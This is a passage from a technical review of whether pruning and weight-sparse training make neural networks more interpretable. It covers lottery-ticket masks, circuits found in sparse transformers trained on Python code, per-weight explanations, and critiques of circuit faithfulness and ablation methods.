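| 1/32 | 81.3 | 14.2 |

Merkle and colleagues conclude that mild pruning helps, but the gain from removing half the weights was only 14 correct answers in 2,500, which could easily be chance. The decline after heavier pruning is larger.

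In another experiment, workers saw heat maps from two versions of the network and rated which was more reasonable. The version that kept an eighth of its weights had the highest average rating, although its images had led to the fewest correct answers in the other test. But the averages differed by only about 0.03 on a scale from −2 to 2, and the workers' ratings hardly agreed with one another.

Even the object test depends partly on what the network relies on, not just on how well the explanation shows it. For one photograph of a chainsaw, the original network relied more on a tree and the pose of the person holding the chainsaw, and only one of five workers identified the object. The version with a quarter of the weights relied on the chainsaw itself, and all five workers identified it. An explanation that showed the tree may have been faithful to the original network, even though it didn't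 help people name the object.

Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, used a measure with a similar limitation, the share of a heat map that falls inside the object's outline. They pruned four image networks and looked for "sweet spots", pruning levels at which both accuracy and the quality of the heat maps improved. ResNet-18 had one with 15% of its weights removed, and ResNet-50 had one with 25.8% removed. Of the two transformers, Swin had only a partial sweet spot and ViT-B/32 had none. Because the study tested many pruning levels with several measures, a few joint improvements could occur by chance. Cassano and colleagues conclude that pruning generally makes networks less interpretable, with some exceptions.

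*Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) is more favourable, reporting that moderate pruning of ResNet-18 made heat maps both sparser and more faithful. Mild pruning may therefore help in some networks, but not reliably, and heavy pruning often makes explanations worse.

### When pruning reveals structure

The best case for pruning comes from a network whose inputs are easy to understand. In *Neural Network Pruning Denoises the Features and Makes Local Connectivity Emerge in Visual Tasks*, Pellegrini and Biroli (2022) used iterative magnitude pruning on a simple, fully connected image network. Each neuron in the first layer starts out connected to every pixel, and the network's design includes no information about which pixels are next to each other.

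After pruning, the neurons' remaining connections were concentrated in small areas of the image. Engineers build this local pattern into convolutional networks, but here it emerged from training and pruning. *Sifting out the features by pruning* (2021), an earlier version of the work, reports that the patterns became more local as pruning continued. The next layer tended to combine similar patterns from nearby places.

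The local structure became clearer with more training images and more meaningful data, which suggests that it reflects what the network learned about images and is not just a side effect of deleting weights. A researcher can see directly which pixels a neuron with this structure uses, but not how later layers turn its activation into an answer.

Pruning can also recover relationships that researchers already know. *Neural Network Pruning by Gradient Descent* (2023) tested pruning on synthetic data in which some inputs affected one label, some several, and some none. The connections left after pruning matched these relationships. In a small network like this, each remaining path links an input to a label, and both have known meanings. Paths deep inside a large network usually don't start and end at units with known meanings.

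How orderly a pruned network's connections are depends on what is done to the remaining weights after pruning, not only on how many weights are zero. When Paganini and Forde pruned individual weights from their digit network and rewound the rest, pruning tended to remove all the connections from unimportant input channels. When they fine-tuned the network instead, this pattern disappeared, although the pruning rule was the same and accuracy was similar.

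### Networks that work without trained weights

A subnetwork can perform a task even if no training has changed its weights. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* with *masks*, which specify which weights to keep and which to set to zero. An untrained network recognises handwritten digits about 10% of the time, the same as guessing. Zhou and colleagues trained the network, noted which weights ended up large, then kept only those weights in the untrained version. Its accuracy rose to nearly 40%. When they favoured large final weights that had also kept the same sign during training, it reached about 80%. They call a mask that makes an untrained network perform better than chance a *supermask*.

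They then trained the masks directly. Each weight *w* kept its random starting value, and the network used

*w*′ = *w* × *b*, where *b* = 1 with probability σ(*m*), and 0 otherwise

Training changed only *m*, which determines how likely the network is to keep the weight. With the remaining weights in each layer scaled up to compensate for the missing ones, the best masks reached 97.8% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 97.7% for a network with trained weights. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the deepest network tested reached 76.3% with a mask and 78.3% with trained weights.

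The effect also occurs in larger networks. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan and colleagues (2019) found a subnetwork of an untrained Wide ResNet-50 that was smaller than a trained ResNet-34 but performed as well on ImageNet. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) created the layers of a translation transformer by applying different masks to one layer of random weights. With pretrained word vectors, it achieved 92–98% of a trained transformer's score on two standard tests.

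These networks still contain learned information in the choice of which weights to keep. The fully connected digit network has 266,000 weights, so its mask consists of 266,000 yes-or-no choices. Zhou and colleagues therefore describe masking as a kind of training.

Finding a subnetwork that performs a task doesn't prove that the original network had learned to do it that way, since the search may have created the mechanism. This concern also applies when researchers prune a model to isolate the part responsible for one task. A useful control is to run the same search on an untrained copy of the network.

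### Pruned language models

Repeated retraining takes a lot of computation, so engineers often prune large language models once and don't retrain them. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó studied this approach in *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), using three models with one to two billion parameters. They compared magnitude pruning with Wanda, which multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input and removes the weights with the lowest products. They trained sparse autoencoders on each model's activations before and after pruning.

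For one model, Gemma 3, pruning seemed to make the activations easier to describe. After Wanda removed 60% of the weights, the share of the activations' variation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct fell from 36.7% to 24.1%. Borobia and colleagues suggest that pruning simplified the activations, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, also rose from 64 to over 110,000. The activations may therefore have become simpler because the model no longer worked.

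Pruning 30% of the weights with Wanda raised perplexity by only about a fifth in the other two models. The share that the autoencoder missed rose by 1.7 percentage points for Llama 3.2 and fell by 0.7 points for Gemma 2. These results show little sign that pruning makes a working language model easier to describe.

Borobia and colleagues also tested which dictionary entries survived pruning. They counted an entry as surviving if the autoencoder for the pruned model had learned a closely matching pattern. When they pruned 30% of Gemma 3's weights with Wanda, 85% of the rarest fifth of entries survived, compared with 35% of the most common fifth. They suggest that pruning destroys general features and preserves specialised ones.

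The autoencoders' starting values are another possible explanation. Two autoencoders trained on the *same* model from different random starts shared only 1–4% of their entries. The much higher survival rates appear to come from comparing autoencoders with the same random start. Training changes a rarely active entry less often, so it may have stayed closer to that shared starting point in both autoencoders.

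Surviving entries were also no more important to the output than lost ones. Removing an entry of either kind changed the output by almost the same amount, with a difference of at most 1.2%. However, the test always replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, and the resulting error could have hidden a real difference between the two groups.

In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed whole attention layers from five language models. This leaves a smaller dense model instead of one with scattered zeros, so the study tests the effect of having fewer layers, not of sparse weights. They used two standard methods to rank the words in a text by importance, then measured how much the model's confidence fell when they removed the top-ranked words. A larger fall suggests a more faithful ranking.

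Removing layers often lowered this score even when accuracy hardly changed. On a set of yes-or-no questions, removing eight of Llama-2's 32 attention layers reduced accuracy only from 77.7% to 76.5%, but reduced the average drop in confidence from 0.28 to 0.11. Sometimes the score rose instead. For example, removing eight layers from Llama-3 raised its score for classifying the sentiment of tweets from 0.02 to 0.22, and raised its accuracy too.

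Some of the declines may not mean that the explanations became less faithful. Pruning tends to make a model less confident, as Tropeano and colleagues acknowledge, and a less confident model's confidence can't fall as far when words are removed. They also compared the rankings with words that four annotators had marked as relevant. The agreement between the two stayed broadly stable as they removed layers, so checking only whether the explanations looked sensible would have missed the changes in the faithfulness scores.

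## Can people read networks trained with few connections?

Pruning starts from a trained dense network, which can spread each calculation over all its weights. Gao and colleagues instead limited the connections during training. When a neuron can read from and write to only a few places, spreading one concept over many neurons uses up connections that the network needs for other things. The researchers expected this to discourage superposition and leave calculations simple enough for a person to follow.

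### Training with a thousandth of the weights

The models were transformers similar to GPT-2, most with eight layers, trained on Python code. In each training step, the optimiser adjusts every weight, including those at zero, and the procedure then keeps the largest entries in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. Suppose a matrix of four weights may keep two and currently holds (0.90, 0, −0.12, 0). If the optimiser changes it to (0.88, 0.11, −0.10, 0.01), the matrix becomes (0.88, 0.11, 0, 0). The second connection has replaced the third, so training determines which connections exist as well as how strong they are.

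Training starts with a dense network and gradually tightens the limit on nonzero weights, usually reaching the target halfway through. In the sparsest models, the target is about 1 nonzero weight in 1,000. Each neuron keeps at least four nonzero weights, which makes it less likely to become permanently inactive. A milder limit applies to activations. Wherever a layer reads, computes or writes values, it keeps the largest quarter and sets the rest to zero.

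The researchers could widen a model without adding connections because the number of nonzero weights doesn't depend on the size of the matrices. Each neuron then has fewer connections, and the model has more ways to arrange them. Widening the models improved their predictions and simplified their circuits. Removing more connections from a model of fixed width made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse.

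### Isolating the part that does a task

To measure how simple the models were, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing some Python code. In one task, it must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must follow a variable's name with ".add" if the variable is a set and "+=" if it is a string.

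For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it. They divided the model into *nodes*, which are individual neurons and *channels*. A channel is a single entry in the hidden state, as a layer reads or writes it, or in the query, key or value vectors of an attention head. An *edge* is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The search learns a mask that keeps some nodes and freezes the rest at their average activation over the training data. It minimises

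task loss + *c* × (number of nodes kept)

where *c* sets the price of a node. The target is a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.86 for the correct token. Unlike the search for a lottery ticket, this one doesn't retrain the weights that remain.

The figure of roughly 16 comes from counting the edges in these circuits, averaging over the tasks, and comparing a sparse model with a dense one that predicts Python equally well. When the researchers removed only a circuit's nodes, the sparse model did very badly on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient by this test.

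Counting edges favours sparse models, however. The search removes nodes, not individual edges, so ten channels feeding ten neurons in a dense model count as 100 edges even if only a few matter. The same twenty nodes in a sparse model might have a handful. Drori (2026) counted nodes instead in a replication, *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, which also questions whether such circuits match the full model's computation. The sparse models still had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, but on the third only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. Counting edges therefore doesn't fully explain the advantage, though its size depends on whether edges or nodes are counted.

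### A circuit that closes quotation marks

Small circuits are useful to people only if people can work out what they do. Gao and colleagues interpreted three by hand. The simplest closes quotation marks and has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works in two steps:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening quotation mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects *where* a quotation starts. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records *which kind* it is.
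2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as a key and the second's as a value. Its query at the end of the string is always about the same, so the head attends to the position where the key is large, which is the opening mark. It copies the value from there to the end of the string. A positive value makes the model predict a double mark, and a negative value a single one.

The words inside the string don't matter because the head skips them. A programmer might describe the task this way, and Gao and colleagues are confident that the model does it this way on their examples.

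The researchers also checked parts of this account on ordinary code. Replacing the query with a constant raised the model's loss by 0.000026, while removing it raised the loss by 0.000147. Treating the query as constant therefore captures about 82% of its effect on the loss. Another node in the circuit was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere, even in code unrelated to the task. The researchers chose that node as a clear example, and say that others have less consistent meanings.

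The circuit's main parts (the two neurons, one query-key channel and one value channel) have 41 edges connecting them to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses nine of those edges. Someone who came across one of these neurons without knowing the task would have a few dozen connections to check. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that a person could discover the circuit by tracing edges instead of starting from a task and pruning.

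### A bracket counter and its blind spot

The second circuit determines whether the model ends a Python list with "]" or "]]". A list inside another list needs two closing brackets, so the model has to track how deeply the lists are nested.

Each opening bracket activates a detector. An attention head then reads the detector at every position so far. Its queries are close to zero and its keys are constant, so it gives every position the same weight and its output is an average:

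depth signal ≈ (sum of the detector's values) / (number of tokens so far)

A second head turns this depth signal into a yes-or-no decision. It uses the signal as its query and has an *attention sink*, a learned constant that absorbs attention when no position scores highly. If the signal is weak, most of the attention goes to the sink and the head contributes little. If the signal is strong, the head attends to the text and makes the model more likely to output "]]".

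Averaging is an unreliable way to count brackets because the average also depends on the length of the text. Suppose the detector outputs 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the head responds to averages above 0.15. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and the model correctly predicts "]]". The same two brackets among 40 tokens give an average of 0.05, and the model wrongly predicts "]". Extra opening brackets earlier in the text should make the model predict "]]" when "]" is correct.

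Gao and colleagues used what they had learned about the model to predict both failures, which they found in the full model as well as the pruned circuit. A code comment containing unmatched brackets made the model close a flat list with "]]", and very long nested lists made it predict "]". The second error closely tracked the weakening of the depth signal. These tests are more convincing than the ablation scores because the circuit was not selected for getting these inputs right.

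Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. This makes it less likely that the weakness is specific to sparse training, and it is some evidence that dense models average too. But dense models could fail on long lists for other reasons, so this result doesn't establish that they use the same mechanism.

The bracket counter is harder to separate from the rest of the model than the quote circuit. The drawing of the simplified circuit shows 7 nodes and 4 edges, but its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model. The simplified version also leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have another 1,217 edges. Gao and colleagues think this circuit would be difficult to trace without data from the task.

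They left out those parts, which seemed redundant, and scaled up the remaining signals to compensate. For example, an attention layer between the two steps appears to amplify the depth signal. Replacing its contribution with a multiple of the original signal raised the model's loss by 0.0007, compared with 0.004 when they removed the contribution. They warn that such rescaling can hide superposition, although they think it was harmless here.

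### How much of the model have people read?

The third circuit determines whether a variable called "current" is a set or a string. When the code contains "current = set()", one attention head copies the name "current" to the position of "set()". When "current" appears again later, a second head uses the name to find that position and copies the type from it. The seven attention channels involved have 100 edges to the rest of the model. Gao and colleagues say only that they "believe" the model works this way, and call the circuit partially interpretable.

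Each of the three explanations took about one researcher-day, including removing nodes that the automatic search had left in and testing the descriptions. The researchers had picked these tasks because they looked simple. They had also built the models, so the results don't show how well anyone else would understand the circuits. The results also don't show how long a person would need to explain a comparable circuit in a dense model. In its own summary of the work, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges of the sparse models that "large parts of their computation remain uninterpreted".

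Some nodes remained polysemantic, especially in circuits for harder tasks. A concept could still be spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may always be worthwhile for a network, or that their models may have been too narrow, with thousands of channels where large sparse autoencoders have millions of dictionary entries.

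A node can also stand for one concept and still be hard to explain, because the size of its activation may carry information. The depth signal in the bracket counter takes different values outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. To see how common this is, the researchers replaced every node in a circuit with a two-valued switch and measured how well the circuit performed. Circuits from wider models generally performed better after this change. But at a fixed width, circuits from models with more nonzero weights performed better, the reverse of the result for circuit size. The data were noisy, but they suggest that sparser weights can simplify a network's wiring while making its signals harder to describe.

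### Explaining one weight at a time

A circuit explains what some weights do in one task, but the same weights may do something else in another. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore looked for a rule describing when a single weight matters anywhere in text like the training data. They tested MLP weights from one of Gao and colleagues' code models, Drori's sparse and dense story models, and Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on general text.

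They switched off one weight at a time and found the positions where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then received those positions, with up to eight tokens of context on either side, and wrote 100 candidate rules as short Python functions. One rule might be that the weight matters when the current token is "import" or "from".

Two measures decide whether a rule is any good. Let *L* be the model's normal loss and *L*ₒ its loss with the weight switched off everywhere. *L*ᵣ is the loss when the weight is on only where the rule applies, and *L*ₙ is the loss when it is on only where the rule doesn't apply. Then

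recovery = 1 − (*L*ᵣ − *L*) / (*L*ₒ − *L*)

inverse = 1 − (*L*ₙ − *L*) / (*L*ₒ − *L*)

Recovery is the share of the weight's effect that the rule accounts for, and inverse is the share found where the rule says the weight shouldn't matter. Suppose the loss is normally 2.3400 and rises to 2.3410 without the weight. If the loss is 2.3402 with the weight on only where the rule applies, recovery is 0.8. If the loss is 2.3409 with the weight on only where the rule doesn't apply, inverse is 0.1.

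The rule's score is the lower of recovery and 1 − inverse, which here is 0.8, above the pass mark of 0.75. A rule may cover at most half the text. A rule that covered a random half would recover about half the weight's effect and score about 0.5, so a rule for a weight with a clear effect rarely passes by chance.

On the strict test, which used ten fresh samples of text, 15.0% of the nonzero weights passed in the sparse code model and 9.6% in the sparse story model, compared with 1.5% in the dense story model and 0.4% in Pythia-70m. In the sparse models, 85–90% of the variation in scores between weights persisted from one sample to another, compared with 47% in Pythia-70m. Many of the apparent explanations in Pythia-70m therefore depended on the sample of text.

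According to the paper's abstract, 12 to 31% of weights have a single short description. That range doesn't match the two sparse models' results on the text used to write the rules (37.3% and 21.4%), on one fresh sample (35.3% and 17.2%) or on the strict test. An earlier version of the abstract, in *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives the results on one fresh sample, which are 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones. The newer range may come from an analysis with different settings, but the paper doesn't explain it. The strict test's figures of about 10 and 15% are the safest to use, because they exclude rules that succeeded only on one lucky sample.

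The pass rates depend on which language model writes the rules. Switching language models changed them by up to 30 percentage points, and stronger language models found more rules that passed. The sparse models had higher pass rates than the dense ones with all four language models tested, so the ranking is much more reliable than the exact percentages.

### What do the other weights do?

On the strict test, 85–90% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models have no reliable rule. Many of these weights have little effect. For example, one neuron in the sparse story model has 86 nonzero input weights, and for 66 of them the effect of removal was too small to analyse. In the code model, the requirement that every neuron keep at least four weights may add to the number of unimportant weights, since Gao and colleagues suspect that it preserves some useless neurons.

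Tiny effects don't account for all the failures. Among weights whose removal raised the loss by at least 0.0001, only about a quarter passed in the sparse models. Some of the rest may have clear roles that the rules couldn't express. Most rules only check whether the current token is on a list, and none can test whether a phrase refers to a person. One weight in the code model affects closing quotation marks, and no rule based on the current token alone could explain it (the best scored −0.98). When rules could also use tokens up to eight positions back, the score rose to 0.83.

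The weights that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim could explain were sometimes more informative than the neuron they belonged to. For example, one neuron in the code model responds to numbers, and its nine nonzero input weights have separate rules for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, among others. The story neuron with 86 inputs seems to detect verbs of speaking. Of its 20 strongest weights, six respond to words such as "said" and "whispered", three lower its activation on verbs such as "thought" and "believed", and seven respond to punctuation. Not all 20 rules pass the test individually; the rule for "would" and "could" has a recovery of only 0.27.

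A successful rule also describes only *when* a weight matters. A reader may know that a weight affects predictions at "import" without knowing what it contributes there or how that combines with the contributions of other weights.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that most parameters in the sparse models can be explained once the zeros are included, since a zero weight does nothing. That would also be true of any other network with 98% of its weights at zero, however hard the remaining 2% were to explain. Comparing the numbers of weights in the two story models, which share an architecture, better shows what sparsity achieved. For every 10,000 weights, the sparse model has about 200 that aren't zero, of which roughly 19 pass the strict test and 181 don't. In the dense model, all 10,000 are nonzero, and about 150 pass while 9,850 don't. Sparse training therefore greatly reduced the number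 of weights that lack a short explanation, but didn't increase the number that have one.

The comparison is a little unfair to the dense model, where many weights usually contribute to the same function, so a single weight has little effect alone and may not be a sensible thing to explain. But this is also part of the case for sparse training, which makes the single weight a more useful unit to explain.

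### Did the missing connections do the work?

The clearest evidence that weight sparsity itself matters comes from models of the same width with different numbers of nonzero weights. Those with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits but made worse predictions, so Gao and colleagues had to add width to get a model that was both capable and simple. Their main comparison between a sparse and a dense model matches their predictive ability, but the sparse model needs extra width to achieve this.

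The models had other features that could make them easier to read:

- **Limited activations.** Allowing fewer nodes to be active helped up to a point, then made the trade-off between circuit size and capability worse. Sparser weights also concentrated the hidden state's values in fewer entries without any direct pressure to do so, so the two kinds of sparsity are hard to separate.
- **A table of word pairs.** The models contain a dense table that records how likely each token is to follow each other token. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, it has about 4.2 million entries. The table is easy to understand, and it saves the sparse part of the model from having to learn these frequencies.
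- **Small attention heads.** Most heads have only 16 channels each for queries, keys and values. The researchers' impression was that smaller heads had clearer meanings.
- **Simple training data.** Language models generated all the Python code, and 10 billion of the 35 billion tokens came from especially simple and repetitive programs. The researchers hoped this would make circuits easier to find in small models, but did not test how much it helped.

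Korznikov and colleagues showed that at least some of these benefits don't require sparse weights. They limited only the number of active neurons, and the neurons in their models were still much easier to describe than those in dense models with the same loss or the same width. They also found small circuits for individual predictions. Their scores can't be compared directly with the edge counts of Gao and colleagues, because the two measure different things in models trained on different data. Together, the studies suggest that sparse weights help simplify the connections between parts, while sparse activations may be a major reason each part has a clear meaning.

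### The price of sparse training

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, both in training and in use, as dense models of similar ability. This is because graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers. The H100, a processor widely used for AI, can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on its matrix units but only about 60 trillion on its general-purpose units. Scattered nonzero weights don't form solid blocks, so it is often faster to multiply all the zeros as well.

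Training is also inefficient because the optimiser has to work out an update for every weight, including the zeros, any of which might need to replace a current connection. Gao and colleagues think better software could narrow the efficiency gap with dense networks, but that scattered sparsity can never close it. Training on more data doesn't solve the problem either, because it improved the models' predictions but generally made their circuits larger.

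They therefore don't expect anyone to build a leading model this way. In a post introducing the work, Gao says the main aim is a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3, from which researchers could learn what to look for in larger models.

### Bridges to dense models

Another option is to train a sparse model as a counterpart to a dense one. Gao and colleagues did this with *bridges*, small learned maps that convert the dense model's hidden state into the sparse model's and back. They placed a bridge before every attention layer and every MLP layer. The training loss penalizes inaccurate conversions. It also penalizes differences between the dense model's predictions and those of hybrids, which start in one model and switch to the other at a bridge.

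A researcher can then find an understandable channel in the sparse model, change it, and use the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. In one test, the researchers gave both models a double-quoted string and altered the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark. Transferring the change made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. In another test, they altered a channel that is strongly active on lines beginning with words such as "while" or "if". Transferring that change made the dense model more likely to end a "return True" line with a colon, but the effect was weaker.

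The tests used two hand-picked channels in small, four-layer models. They show that a feature found in the sparse model corresponds to something that affects the dense model's output, but not that the dense model computes or uses that feature through the same circuit.

### Attempts at larger scale

Gao and colleagues say it remains a challenge to scale their models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. Later studies have used larger models, but only by relaxing the sparsity, narrowing the task or changing the method.

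Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers with about 416 million weights each, including those set to zero. The models predicted the next step in simple logic proofs written in Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. The sparsest model had 90% of its weights at zero, leaving about 42 million, and the one whose circuits they studied most closely had 75% at zero, leaving about 104 million. That is a large number of connections, but a network that keeps one weight in four is much less sparse than one that keeps one in a thousand, and the models learned only nine kinds of proof step.

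Sheng and Fu used circuits to study how extraction methods affect researchers' conclusions, and did not test whether people could understand the circuits. Their comparison of dense and 75%-sparse models bears on the hope of learning about dense models from sparse ones. The two seemed to use many of the same attention heads, but much of this agreement disappeared when the researchers broke ties between equally ranked heads at random. The overlap between groups of connections was low, and sometimes close to chance.

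Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoided training a sparse model from the beginning. They took each weight matrix *W* of an existing dense model and approximated it as the product of two sparse matrices:

*W* ≈ *AB*

Information passes through intermediate units between *A* and *B*. Each unit receives the inputs that have nonzero weights in its column of *A* and contributes to the outputs that have nonzero weights in its row of *B*. Researchers can switch these units off one at a time, as they would with neurons.

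They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small this way, then briefly trained the remaining weights. For comparison, they trained a sparse model from scratch using Gao and colleagues' method. Both models had about 27 million nonzero weights and almost the same loss, 3.44 for the converted model and 3.45 for the one trained from scratch. The conversion used 20.6 million tokens, compared with 2.9 billion for training from scratch.

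The two models had circuits of broadly similar size on two of four tasks. On the other two, removing the circuits from the model trained from scratch made little difference to its performance or even improved it, so the circuits weren't necessary. This suggests that sparse training doesn't guarantee useful circuits, but it isn't a fair test of the original training method, because about a third of this model's weights were nonzero and the researchers had turned off the limit on activations.

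Yan and colleagues also tried to isolate the effect of sparse connections. They used two methods to factor one of GPT-2's matrices exactly into two dense matrices, and found that the resulting circuits needed more edges than those from the sparse factors. This rules out factoring alone as the source of the smaller edge counts. But each dense unit connects to nearly every input and output, 3,840 in all for this matrix, so a circuit with even one dense unit has thousands of edges. The method therefore partly guarantees that sparse factors give fewer edges, and the lower counts don't establish that sparse units are easier to understand.

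The method can be applied to much larger models, though so far only in part. In Qwen3.5-27B, which has 27 billion parameters, the researchers replaced a single matrix. They interpreted individual units only in GPT-2. They labelled six of the highest-ranked units in a circuit for choosing a year later than a given one, based on the passages that activated each unit most. Four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements, and the other two to grammar or names.

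## Do small circuits show what the whole network computes?

A supermask makes an untrained network recognise digits by keeping only some of its random weights, so searching for the supermask creates the mechanism. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), Drori tested whether the pruning method of Gao and colleagues can also create mechanisms instead of finding existing ones.

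### A replication with simple stories

Drori trained one dense and three weight-sparse transformers on two billion tokens of simple stories. Each had two layers, and the sparsest kept 1 weight in 500. There were three tasks:

- choose a pronoun to match a name ("when leo ran to the beach, he")
- choose a pronoun to match the first of two names ("when leo went to the shop, mia urged him")
- end a sentence with a question mark or a full stop.

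The sparse models' circuits were usually smaller than the dense model's, and they also looked interpretable. In the two-name task, for example, some nodes respond to male or female names. An attention head reads mainly from the start of the sentence, where the first name is, and copies these nodes' signal to the end. A node there is positive if the first name is female, and it makes "him" less likely.

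These readings all come from the pruned model, so they show how the circuit works. Drori then checked whether the full model works the same way.

### Comparing the circuits with the full model

In the first test, Drori replaced the pronoun task with a nonsense one. The "correct" next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, as in "when rita went to the woods, when". Nothing in the stories would teach a model this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with over 95% accuracy. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. Circuit size is therefore somewhat informative, but a small, accurate circuit does not by itself show that the model had learned the task.

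Another circuit, for the real pronoun task, does not show an important part of the full model's method. In the full model, one attention head attends strongly from the last word to the name. The pruned version has no query or key nodes, so the head attends equally to every word. It still works because the remaining value nodes are strongly active on names and almost inactive on other words, so an average over all the words contains little except information about the name.

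Some nodes also changed meaning after pruning. One detected questions in the pruned model, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence did not indicate whether the sentence was a question. Another node's activation at the last word tracked the gender of the first name, but only in the pruned model. A third node changed less. It was positive on male names before pruning and negative on female names afterward. If it was near zero for the other gender in each case, it was higher for male names than for female names in both models.

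The last test used the two-name task. The prompts for pruning always paired a male name with a female one, so two rules gave the right answer:

- use the gender of the first name
- use the opposite of the second name's gender.

The rules disagree when both names have the same gender. After "when leo went to the shop, alex urged", the first rule gives "him" and the second gives "her". The full model was right on 89% of mixed prompts and 81% of same-gender prompts, so it can't have relied on the second rule alone. Drori pruned the model 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs produced circuits that reached the target loss. Many of these circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, which means they used only the second rule.

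Adding same-gender prompts to the pruning data would presumably have excluded that rule. But researchers studying a less familiar behaviour may not know which prompts to add.

Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed, and says the results reveal little about whether sparse training is promising. The four tests did not include circuits from the dense model, so they can't show whether sparse training makes circuits more or less faithful. However, at least one of the original circuits, the bracket counter, correctly predicted how the full model would fail on unfamiliar inputs.

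### How normalisation can hide a missing signal

Pruned circuits may need so few nodes partly because of *normalisation*, a step in which a transformer divides its hidden state by a measure of the state's overall size. Suppose that just before the model predicts a word, the part of the hidden state that favours the correct word measures 10, and unrelated activity at right angles to it measures 30. The overall size is √(10² + 30²), or about 31.6, so the useful part becomes 10/31.6, or 0.32. (Real models divide by a fixed fraction of this size, which doesn't affect the comparison.)

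Now suppose pruning leaves the useful part at 0.5 and the rest at 0.5. The overall size is about 0.71, so the useful part becomes 0.5/0.71, or 0.71, after normalisation. The normalised signal has more than doubled, so the circuit seems to do the task by itself, even though it supplies only 5% of the signal the full model used.

Drori found that the hidden state just before the final normalisation was indeed smaller in pruned models. To correct for this, Drori froze normalisation so that the pruned model divided by the same number as the full model. In the example, the useful part would then be 0.5/31.6, or about 0.016. With normalisation frozen, circuits had to be much larger to reach a given loss.

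However, freezing normalisation did not reliably make the circuits faithful. On same-gender prompts, it improved the circuits from a model 3,072 channels wide but worsened those from a model 1,024 channels wide. Drori tuned the pruning settings separately for each case and suspects that luck in the tuning could explain the difference.

Normalisation can also distort comparisons between dense and sparse models. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a trained image transformer and retrained the rest. For each of 100 kinds of object, Zhang searched for a circuit that reproduced the model's own decisions. During the search, normalisation could not divide by less than it did in the full model. Lifting this limit reduced the agreement between circuit and model (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) from 0.78 to 0.63 for the dense model, but only from 0.74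 to about 0.70 for the models with 90% of their weights removed. Without the limit, dense circuits would therefore need more nodes to match their model equally well, which would make the pruned circuits look simpler.

With the limit in place, the pruned models' circuits were slightly larger, at 15.6–15.9% of all nodes compared with 15.0% for the dense model. They contained 3 to 9 times fewer weights, but only because the whole model had fewer. This is evidence that pruning doesn't simplify circuits, but it isn't evidence against sparse training. Zhang suggests that a network trained with sparse weights can organise its computation around them, whereas pruning removes weights from a computation that is already organised. Drori proposes checking whether weight-sparse models still have smaller circuits when researchers use a more faithful pruning method.

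### What should replace the missing parts?

Every test of a circuit needs a rule for what happens to the nodes outside it. Setting them to zero is simplest, but zero may be an unusual value for a node and can disrupt the whole model. Mean ablation, which Gao and colleagues used, replaces a node's activity with its average across texts, which keeps whatever is constant and removes what varies. Resample ablation replaces a node's activity with its activity on another text.

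Drori usually found much smaller circuits with zero ablation than with mean ablation and used zero ablation for the rest of the study, but later questioned that choice. Mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, but the one for the simple pronoun task would have had about 100 nodes. A commenter on the post reported finding smaller circuits with mean ablation. All four tests used zero ablation, so they apply less directly to the original circuits. They also cast doubt on choosing whichever method gives the smaller circuit, as Draye and colleagues did in their sparse attention work.

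The right choice of ablation depends partly on the question. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows this with a tiny transformer built from a known program. At each position, the transformer outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every text. This connection seems unnecessary under resample ablation, which replaces the position information with an identical copy, but essential under zero ablation, which destroys it. An earlier study judged three automatic search methods that used resample ablation against the zero-ablation answer, and they appeared to fail. All three recovered the circuit perfectly once they were adapted to remove single connections and judged against the resample-ablation answer.

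Gao and colleagues give a practical reason to prefer mean ablation to swapping activity between paired prompts. In their task about a variable's type, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name. Swapping activity between them leaves the name unchanged, so the test would miss the part of the circuit that copies the name.

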